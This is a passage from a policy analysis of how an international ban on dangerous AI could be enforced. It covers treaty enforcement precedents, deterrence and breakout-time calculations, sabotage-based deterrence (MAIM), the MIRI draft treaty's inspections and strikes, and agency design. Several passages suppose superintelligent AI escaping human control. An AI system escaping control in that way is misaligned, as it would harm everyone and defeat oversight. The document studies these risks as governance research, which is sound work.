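When a member of the Montreal Protocol breaks the rules, a committee first looks for the reason and can recommend help. Russia and several of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production as their economies collapsed. Foreign governments paid to close the Russian plants, which stopped production in 2000. Members can also suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled gases, but they have relied mostly on aid and persuasion.

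A major test of the Montreal Protocol began around 2012, when emissions of CFC-11 started to rise although its production was banned worldwide. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the rise in 2018 after studying air samples from remote stations. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Air sampling allowed scientists to detect the violation without access to the factories.

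The treaty also addressed an easier problem. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and American officials calculated that their country would gain from large cuts even if it acted alone. The trade rules probably helped bring in the last countries, but they enforced an agreement that most governments already wanted.

### The record compared

| Case | What the treaty banned | How others found the breach | Who could punish | What they did | Result |
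|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Making nuclear weapons | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | Security Council | Sanctions and forced dismantling | Programme ended, but invasion followed in 2003 |
| North Korea, nuclear | Making nuclear weapons | Samples and satellite images | Security Council | Temporary freeze, then sanctions from 2006 | A nuclear-armed state |
| Iran, nuclear | Making nuclear weapons and hiding nuclear work | Exiles, then inspectors | Security Council | Sanctions, a deal, then air strikes by two countries | No known bomb, but missing uranium |
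| Syria, chemical | Possessing or using chemical weapons | Investigations after attacks | OPCW members and Security Council | Removal of declared stocks, air strikes, loss of vote | Further attacks after 2013 |
| Soviet Union, biological | Developing or stockpiling biological weapons | A defector | Security Council, with a Soviet veto | Private pressure from Britain and the United States | Admission in 1992, but no full inspection |
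| China, ozone | Producing CFC-11 | Air samples | Treaty members and China itself | Chinese raids on factories | Emissions fell |

Violations in Iraq and the Soviet Union went undetected for years. North Korea's were detected early, but the Security Council still did not stop it from building a bomb. Penalties worked best where the offending government had little at stake, as with China's CFC factories, or had just lost a war. The Council's permanent members repeatedly protected governments they were close to. The veto, which Baruch wanted to remove, has therefore been a serious weakness, although it would not have decided a conflict between the great powers themselves.

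Enforcement was also slow. The UN first sanctioned Iran four years and four months after exiles revealed the Natanz plant. At the pace of improvement the MIRI draft assumes, the compute needed for a dangerous AI model would fall more than a hundredfold in that time, so a violator that initially needed a large data centre might need only a small room by the end of the dispute.

### Which comparisons with AI hold

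*Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2025 study of AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials found unevenly around the world. This description partly fits AI chips but does not fit software at all.

| | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, one by one | No |
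| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How much does a violator need? | An amount set by physics | Fewer as methods improve | One copy |
| How much do civilians use it? | Very little | An enormous amount | An enormous amount |
| What can outsiders detect? | Radioactive traces, and the shock of a test | Heat and electricity use at large sites | Almost nothing |

The clearest idea to carry over from 1946 is that merely possessing something can be a violation. The MIRI draft applies this idea to undeclared chip clusters above a set limit. A cluster just above that limit would fit in a cupboard, whereas a uranium-separation plant of the 1940s was enormous.

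The nuclear agency's method of accounting for material also suits a chip register, but its unit of measurement, the "significant quantity" of uranium needed for a bomb, has stayed the same for decades. If that quantity shrank as quickly as the compute needed for a model of a given capability, it would fall from 25 kg to less than 1 kg in three years, and the agency would have to keep rewriting its rules.

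Model weights are more like germs than uranium. A single vial of germs can grow into a large stock, and a single stolen file of weights can run on any suitable computer. The comparison is worrying because governments never managed to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

The Montreal Protocol supports the use of trade restrictions, within limits. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but in 1993 the treaty's members decided that it was not feasible to restrict imports of goods that were made with CFCs and no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Much of AI's output poses the same problem, because a chair designed by a banned model looks the same as any other chair.

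Civilian demand may be the largest difference between nuclear and AI controls. Bomb-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, so countries give up little by renouncing it. About 440 reactors produce the world's nuclear electricity from less enriched fuel. The chips that could train a forbidden model also do ordinary commercial work. A ban on large training runs would still allow most everyday uses of the chips, but it would deny companies future products they expect to be extremely valuable.

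Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments built and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before the 1946 talks, but governments may have to decide how to control AI without having seen comparable harm. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed them but did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI research as far more open than the nuclear research of the 1940s. The leading companies are less open now, though anyone can still download many capable models.

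The most troubling point Zaidi and Dafoe make is that there is no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop giving a country a military advantage. With nuclear weapons, a country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from building more bombs, so it can eventually accept a limit.

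## Whether a ban on dangerous AI could be credible

If more capable AI keeps giving countries a military advantage, a government that signs a ban will always have some reason to break it. A ban is credible if a government that considers cheating expects others to stop it or make it lose more than it would gain. Governments that intend to comply have to believe this too. Otherwise, each may start a secret project because it assumes its rivals already have one.

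The argument that governments could credibly enforce a ban needs five premises:

1. A treaty can define breaches clearly.
2. Inspectors or intelligence agencies will find breaches in time.
3. The governments that have to act will believe the evidence.
4. Those governments have a strong enough response.
5. They will use it, even against a great power.

All five have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan would be more likely to fail than to work.

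### When a penalty deters

The threat of a penalty deters a government only if the loss it expects from cheating is larger than the gain:

*d* × *r* × *L* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that others detect the breach, and *r* is the chance that they respond if they detect it. *L* is the loss that the response would inflict, and *G* is the gain from cheating compared with complying. The relevant values are the violator's own estimates, because its government decides whether to cheat.

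Suppose a government puts the chance that its cheating is detected at 0.8, and the chance of a response if it is detected at 0.5. It then sees a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of being penalized, so the penalty has to exceed *G*/0.4, or 2.5 times the gain, to deter it. If cheating were worth $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $250 billion.

| Chance of detection | Chance of a response | The penalty must exceed |
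|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 times the gain |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.1 times the gain |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 times the gain |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 times the gain |

Better sensors do little to deter a violator who doubts that anyone will act on a detected violation. Political will, which engineers can't supply, makes more difference in this example.

The condition assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when punished, as it would if sanctions came after it had finished a forbidden model. If there were time, destroying the model before anyone could use it would work better than only punishing the violator afterwards. The violator would then get the gain only 60% of the time, so a penalty of 1.5 times the gain would be enough to deter it.

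### When there is time to prevent a breach

To stop a project before it succeeds, other governments need

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Breakout time is the time between first breaching the ban and reaching the forbidden capability. It depends heavily on how many chips the violator has. The table is based on the assumptions that a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40% of which go into useful training.

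| Violator's chips | Training time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at a hidden site | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 at a hidden site | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 in a declared data centre that the government seizes | 29 days |

Preparing the data and deploying the finished model would add to these times, while better training methods would shorten them. If the required compute fell threefold a year, the owner of the smallest site could wait two years for better methods, then train for less than 11 months.

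A seizure would be easy to detect, because the government would have to expel the inspectors or switch off their cameras. Other countries would then have about four weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, which is too little time for sanctions to have much effect. Detecting the hidden site of 10,000 chips would take up most of the available time. If it took eight months, other countries would have about six weeks left to respond.

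The MIRI draft lets countries keep their AI chips under monitoring, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. If the world instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling them because the chips also run useful services and they think monitoring can work. Giving up that delay makes fast detection and fast decisions much more important.

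### What governments believe about superintelligence

What a government expects to gain from cheating on a ban depends on what it thinks superintelligence would do. If superintelligence would escape anyone's control, the first country to build it would gain nothing and would probably share in the disaster. A government that was sure of this would comply without being threatened. If superintelligence would instead give its owner lasting dominance, the threat of a later penalty could not deter cheating, because the owner would be too strong to punish. Others would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

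Most leaders would probably be unsure whether they could keep control of a dangerous AI. Suppose a leader thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as dominance would be good. Even with no penalty, breaking the ban would then seem worthwhile only if the leader were more than 90% sure of keeping control.

Fear of a rival can cancel out this caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, contrasts that race with a nuclear standoff. Let *s* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

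(*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*) / *s*.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,002 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 9,010 if the chance is 10%. More destructive weapons and safer arsenals both make an attack less attractive.

An AI race lacks this protection. Let *s* now be the chance that whoever builds AGI keeps control of it, and *V* the value of winning. A government that builds AGI first can expect *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*. If it waits while its rival builds AGI with the same chance of keeping control, it still suffers the disaster with probability 1 − *s* and wins nothing, so it can expect about −(1 − *s*)*D*. The disaster term is the same in both cases, so racing is better whenever *sV* exceeds *I*, regardless of how large *D* is.

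This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If the government believed that its restraint would keep the rival from building AGI, the danger would again be a reason to wait. So a credible ban could partly sustain itself, because each side would be less tempted to break it if it expected the other to comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another game-theory paper, concludes that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

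Specialists disagree about how likely lasting dominance is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt it because AI may improve without a sudden jump, a rival may steal the leader's model, and nuclear weapons may still deter a country that has better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that once AI does its own research at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Nobody has seen this happen, so leaders would have to rely on theory.

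Even a government that believed superintelligence was uncontrollable might be tempted to break the ban. It might want a forbidden model that was far better at hacking but, in its view, still weak enough to control. It could intend to stop short of superintelligence and misjudge where to stop.

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to reduce the advantage of winning the AI race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend greater resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening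 preventive war. A country that could withstand a rival's AI would have less reason to panic. But resilience would also make a ban that depends on sabotage harder to enforce, because AI projects that can withstand attack are harder to stop. Resilience would also do little against an AI system that nobody controlled.

### Defining, finding and proving a breach

A compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, defines a ban fairly clearly. Rules on research and on the use of finished models are much harder to define, because a developer can approach the forbidden activity gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". A company might let AI do 50% of its research this year, 60% next year and 70% the year after, and a rival might never see a single change big enough to justify a confrontation.

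Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No one has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, but this is weak evidence that the threat works, since other countries may have had no reason to try. Vague limits also suit one government's threat better than a treaty. A treaty may need dozens of governments to agree that someone has broken it, and the violator's allies will exploit any doubt.

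Detection is most promising for large declared sites and least promising for hidden clusters and better algorithms. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1 model. The Chinese company released it in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Inspectors who counted only chips could also miss such an advance.

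False alarms might start a conflict. Arnold imagines American officials who see China buying up advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. An agreed chip register and inspections would let China show where the chips had gone, so American officials would not have to guess from satellite images and intercepted messages.

Whoever finds a breach must still convince other governments of it, and even solid evidence may not persuade one that would lose trade by imposing sanctions. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would have to give everything it learned to the United States and China. Each would also run its own verification effort, so the two could check each other's claims. Other countries would depend more on the technical body, or on whichever of the two countries they trusted.

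The MIRI draft's rule against undeclared clusters makes violations easier to prove, because an inspector who finds 5,000 unregistered chips doesn't need evidence of what the chips were used for. To prove illegal training at a declared site, inspectors would still need records of what the chips had done.

### Why governments keep treaties

Scholars of international law disagree about how much compliance depends on penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money or trained officials, and the time that economic and social changes take. They recommended managing compliance through regular reporting, technical help and negotiation rather than sanctions, which they considered costly and seldom effective.

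Some breaches of an AI ban would fit this account. A small country might have no official who could audit a data centre, and a university might miscount its training compute. A visiting engineer could fix either problem, so threatening sanctions would be pointless.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged this view in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They pointed out that countries may keep treaties mainly because the treaties require little. Switzerland, for instance, would keep a treaty against building aircraft carriers because it is landlocked and has no use for them. The three measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what countries would otherwise have done. Countries can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs larger penalties.

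A ban on frontier AI would be shallow for a country with no frontier developer, since it would require little change in behavior, and very deep for the United States or China. Its depth would also depend on what leaders believed. A president who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would want to stop building it anyway, so the ban would require much less of that president than of one who expected to control it. Managing compliance without penalties might be enough for the first president, but penalties would be necessary for the second, and an election could replace one with the other.

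Countries can penalize violators without using force. *Outcasting* (2011), by Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, describes how international law often works by shutting violators out of the benefits of cooperation. A country that breaks trade rules, for example, may lose some of its access to other members' markets. An AI regime could likewise withhold chips, trade or a place in a joint laboratory. This depends on members having something the violator wants and can't get elsewhere.

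*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why two rivals may fail to make a deal that both would prefer to an arms race. Each needs enough inspection to be sure that the other complies, but the same inspection may expose weaknesses that the other could exploit in a war. If assurance requires more inspection than is safe to allow, no level of inspection is acceptable.

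This problem is severe for AI when the penalty for cheating is an attack on data centres, because the chip register that inspectors use to find them would also help an attacker target them. A government that expected air strikes to follow an alarm would have good reason to hide its chips, even if it had no forbidden project. More forceful penalties can therefore make detection harder. Separate sites for military and civilian AI would limit what inspectors learned about weapons, but the civilian data centres would be just as useful as targets.

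### The possible responses

| Response | How quickly it works | What the violator loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying it chips | Months or years | Future growth in computing power | It can go on using the chips it has |
| Economic sanctions | Months or years | Trade, investment and foreign assets | The countries that impose them lose trade too |
| Exclusion from the joint lab | Immediately | Shared models and income | It may expect its own AI to be better |
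| Sabotage | Days to months | Equipment and training progress | It can repair the damage and start again |
| Military force | Hours to days after a decision | Data centres and power supplies | War, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere |

Denying a country chips works best before it breaches a ban. A country that never had 100,000 chips can't seize them, and it would struggle to make its own. Once a project has begun, denial mostly limits what the project can do next. Denial would also be less effective against the two main powers, the United States and China, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and China makes some of its own.

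Exclusion from a joint lab would be a serious penalty for a middle-sized country that relied on the lab for powerful AI, but a minor one for a government that had just built something stronger. Exclusion would be more effective if the best models a member used stayed on the lab's own computers, because a member that had downloaded the weights could keep using them after it was expelled.

Sabotage ranges from corrupting a training run to destroying hardware. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack that disabled 11% of the chips in the 29-day breakout above would lengthen it to about 33 days. To double the time, the attacker would have to disable half the chips. Corrupting the model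 might delay the developer less, because developers save copies during training and can go back to an earlier one.

Force could do much more damage before it was too late, but it might not destroy the project if the developer had already copied the weights to another site. So the fastest responses are also the most dangerous, while chip denial and sanctions can probably succeed only if detection comes very early. A treaty could give these slower measures more time to work by keeping breakout times long, for example with limits on how many chips any one site may hold.

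### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. This form of deterrence needs no treaty to begin. Under MAIM, each major power watches its rivals' AI projects. If a rival seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, or to risk losing control of it, the others disable the project. Because every government expects this, none tries for dominance.

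The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither side dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, the threat is instead to attack the project before it succeeds, so the attacker can remain anonymous and doesn't need weapons that could survive a superintelligent enemy.

Governments would start with the mildest measures and escalate:

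1. They spy on the project and covertly degrade its training runs.
2. They attack its computers openly.
3. They physically destroy data centres or power supplies.
4. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To reduce the danger, the proposal would have governments explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals felt they had to strike early. The main activity to deter would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research.

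MIRI finds that the plan fails several conditions for successful deterrence. Once a government has AI systems doing all of its research, others may have little time to stop it. Foreign spies would also struggle to judge what a new model could do, since its own developers often can't predict this. The plan's supporters say that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

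The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a government. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND observed that a government which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project others destroy. A government therefore has little reason not to try. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and sabotage has a 90% chance of ending it. The project is still worth attempting if success is worth more than $2 trillion, and a government that expected success to bring lasting dominance would value it at far more.

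Some evidence from war games supports this criticism. In the exercises that MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not seen cyberattacks or air strikes end AI development in any game, but admits that the sample is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as more likely to slow AI than to stop it permanently.

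Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful. A government that has to protect its project against sabotage has less money for research, and its refusal to negotiate gives others time to recognise the danger. They say that most forecasts allow months or years for automated research to produce superintelligence. They aim to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on inspections and limits. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a temporary measure, but it gives less support to a ban that might have to last for decades.

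The risk of war is a more serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide not to attack because they considered nuclear war a greater risk than American dominance. If American leaders expected this, they could keep building dangerous AI. The threat of attack would not deter them, though it might still frighten both sides.

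Fear of attack could also lead a government to strike first. In Arnold's scenario, each side expects the other to attack it if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack before that happens. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if governments secured their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Laboratories need strong security to keep thieves from copying their models, and that security may also block hacking and sabotage, the first steps of the escalation ladder, even if nobody intends to weaken deterrence.

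Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, because a government that feared for its survival might attack a rival's data centres whether or not the policy had a name. They add that agreed warnings could make a mistaken attack less likely. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove the fear. However, a government that had publicly promised to attack would find it harder to wait for better evidence, because waiting would make its next threat less believable.

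### Enforcement in the MIRI draft

MIRI's essay on MAIM recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. MIRI's draft treaty does this and adds a formal procedure for handling suspected breaches.

A country that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation. The accused country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can request a challenge inspection. The AI treaty's Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, must approve the inspection by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.

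If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" such as sabotage, the seizure of chips and air strikes on data centres. The draft describes these actions as a last resort, to follow sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council unless the matter is urgent. Those who take them must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop. They must try to spare civilians, and they may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change a government.

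The procedure allows five days for an explanation and one for access, which would leave about three weeks of the 29-day breakout for the Council to deliberate, the inspectors to work and someone to respond. But the Council has no deadline for deciding. Each country can also receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. If a search flagged 200 suspicious buildings in one country, visiting them all would take ten years at that limit.

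The consensus rule is a larger flaw because it would give the two countries most able to build superintelligence the strongest protection from the treaty's own institutions. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block any inspection, including inspections of its own sites, and any formal finding against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, but no single country can block a challenge inspection under that treaty.

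To get round this, the draft lets any member take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if there is "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The member would judge the evidence itself. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but because its decisions require consensus, the United States could block any condemnation of an American air strike, a protection that a smaller country would not have.

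The legal basis is doubtful as well. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". International lawyers have long disputed whether this permits a strike to prevent an imminent attack. Striking a training run because it might produce a dangerous model months later would require a much broader reading of the article.

Members would promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. But a member whose data centres were attacked would probably deny that the attack was justified, and a country outside the treaty would not have made the promise. The promise would offer very little protection if either country had nuclear weapons. An attack based on a false alarm could start a war without preventing any forbidden AI.

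Scher and colleagues defend the provision by arguing that governments would act anyway if they believed superintelligence was about to kill everyone. Writing the rules down would at least make the threat clearer and limit its use. This argument is persuasive when there is strong evidence and the target is a weak state. It is much less persuasive between nuclear powers, because each would have to believe that the other would risk its own cities over a data centre.

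The same threat would apply to countries that left the treaty. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

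Such switches would cut the time needed to act from weeks to minutes and avoid the need for missiles. They would have to resist tampering by the host country, and they would give each government power over part of the other's economy. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either government might fear that the other would use its switch for reasons unrelated to AI. Temporary shutdowns would do less harm than permanent ones if someone made a mistake, but they would give a government that had seized a site more time to disable the switch.

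### Acting against a great power

Whether others would respond to a violation depends most on who broke the ban. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, its own government could send the police and cut off the electricity. That threat would be credible as long as the government supported the ban. A government that secretly approved of the project might not enforce the ban, so foreign inspectors would have to watch the government as well as the company.

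The United States and China together could also put great pressure on a country without nuclear weapons by denying it chips, restricting its trade and threatening force. Few countries would expect to withstand pressure from both. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a coalition led by the two could bring nearly every other country into the agreement or suppress its AI development. Joint pressure would be much less likely if the violator were an ally of one of them, as the record of vetoes in the UN Security Council suggests.

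Smaller members may also leave enforcement to others. The automatic trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues suggested for certified countries would reduce this problem, but they would not lead a government to start a war.

The most believable threat against the United States or China may be that the other would leave the ban. If China found a forbidden American project, it could restart its own, and American leaders would have little reason to think it was bluffing. China could do this without a vote or a missile strike. The threat works only if the country making it could catch up. China might be able to close the six-month gap that Scher and colleagues estimated, but a secret project that ran for two years could open a much wider one.

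Leaving the ban would also bring back the danger it was meant to prevent. If a government is convinced that superintelligence would escape control, its rival might doubt that it would carry out a threat to leave, because it would expect to share in the resulting disaster. The government could resume only part of its work, or first demand an inspection of the suspected site, but a limited response would also penalize the rival less.

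The premise that others will respond is reasonable for companies and most countries, but weak for the two countries that matter most. Penalties probably could not sustain a ban between those two if either government firmly expected lasting dominance. A ban would have a better chance if both feared losing control and mainly needed to know that the other had not started. Inspections and long breakout times could assure them of this, because each would know it had months to react before a hidden project could succeed.

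## How the functions could be divided among agencies

The way a treaty divides the functions among agencies affects how far states can trust each function. Governments that admit foreign inspectors will want to know what else the inspectors' agency does. An inspection agency that also runs an AI laboratory may overlook that laboratory's faults, or rival developers may suspect that it does.

### Three agencies for four functions

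The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative assigns its four functions to three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set standards and enforce the ban on dangerous AI. The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop safe AI and share the proceeds with member states and their citizens. An IT Security Agency would develop and certify governance-support systems. All three would belong to one intergovernmental organisation, which would eventually ask the UN General Assembly to bring it into the UN system but would keep full control of its own affairs.

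The number falls from four to three because the safety agency would have two functions, standards and enforcement. Combining them helps because inspectors learn which rules they can't check and how developers get around rules, and they can tell the people who write them. Both functions also need the same scarce specialists. National regulators often combine rule-writing and enforcement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, writes safety rules for reactors, licenses and inspects them, and fines their owners.

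But a company that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fines can go to court. International bodies usually control less of the process; the UN's aviation and nuclear agencies, for example, leave penalties to others. The Initiative's safety agency would write the rule, look for the breach and order a halt, so it would need an outside judge more than they do.

The agency might also be slow to admit that one of its own standards was wrong. If it licensed a model that later caused a disaster, its investigators might have to blame the colleagues who designed the test. The United States made its transport accident investigators independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 to avoid a similar conflict.

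### What other designs include

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started with eight functions. Four concern technology: safety research, scientific consensus, building frontier AI and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues grouped these functions into four possible institutions:

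- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or build AI and give underserved countries access to it;
- an AI Safety Project, which would bring researchers together to make AI safer.

They do not claim this grouping is the best. For example, the Collaborative could easily absorb the Safety Project, since it would do some safety research anyway.

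Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and sorted them into seven models. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, would create a safety commission, a joint laboratory and a court. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a "regime complex" will emerge rather than a single organisation. A regime complex is a collection of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes five bodies, including one to settle disputes.

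| Design | Bodies or models | What it adds to the Initiative's list | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | Safety agency, joint lab, IT security agency | – | A body for scientific assessment, a court |
| Ho and colleagues | The four institutions above | Scientific assessment, help in applying standards | A body that enforces bans, governance-support systems |
| Maas and Villalobos | Scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, shared benefits | Scientific assessment, a political forum, emergency response | Governance-support systems |
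| *A Narrow Path* | International AI Safety Commission, a joint lab called GUARD, International AI Tribunal | A court | An agency for governance-support systems |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Political council, scientific commission, agency for standards and monitoring, joint lab, means of settling disputes | Scientific advice, a political council, dispute settlement | An agency for governance-support systems |
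| Carnegie Endowment | Many bodies for science, standards, shared benefits and collective security | Scientific assessment | A central authority, a joint lab as a main function |

Several of these designs make sharing benefits a separate function, whereas the Initiative leaves it to the lab. This affects who gains, because a lab that pays dividends rewards its members, while Ho and colleagues' Collaborative would also have to train people, build infrastructure and work with local businesses in countries that could not otherwise use AI. Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would help those countries better than existing development programmes do.

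The Initiative's most important omission is a separate scientific body. A safety agency that assessed the dangers itself would have a reason to exaggerate them to justify a larger budget, while the lab would have a reason to play them down. Ho and colleagues want to keep the scientists clearly separate from the governments that act on their findings. They compare their proposed commission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which aims to inform policy without prescribing it. A recent assessment by that panel had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, so a commission would have had less to assess. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, and the Initiative could rely on that panel instead of creating another.

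The other designs in the table have no agency for governance-support systems, but their monitoring bodies could do this work, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does.

### Promoting a technology and policing it

A single organisation with a laboratory and a safety agency would have to both promote and restrain AI. The United States gave one agency both jobs for nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in 1954 told it to encourage a private nuclear industry while protecting the public from accidents.

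The two duties soon conflicted. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts revised the study for larger reactors and found that the toll could reach 45,000, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some government experts testified that the official safety rules were based on weak evidence.

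Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while another agency took over research and weapons. But many regulators kept the same jobs and habits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators. A separate agency can also be too strict, because the public blames it for accidents but gives it no credit for useful reactors. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

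American offshore drilling is an even closer parallel, because its regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also brought in money. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the government split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still has a double mandate. Its statute of 1956 requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and, as far as it can, to ensure that its help serves no military purpose. One director general oversees both sides. Combining them helps to attract members, because poorer countries get help with cancer treatment, farming and power stations. The agency can also withhold this help. In 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board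 suspended or cut 22 of its 55 aid projects there. Before that, the agency had been helping Iran with nuclear technology while investigating whether it was hiding a weapons programme.

The IAEA has a milder conflict of interest than the Initiative's organisation would, because it pays no dividends. The agency loses no income if a reactor fails an inspection, but the Initiative's members could lose billions of dollars if the joint lab's model failed a safety test. This is a good reason to put the lab in a separate organisation, or at least to fund the safety agency from fixed contributions that don't depend on the lab's sales.

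Separating the lab from the regulator would make it harder to reward compliance with access to the lab's AI. A single organisation could cut off a member's access as soon as inspectors found a violation, while two organisations would need a rule in both treaties to do the same. That rule would be easy enough to write, but if one organisation both regulated AI and profited from it, the resulting distrust could be hard to repair.

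### One organisation or several

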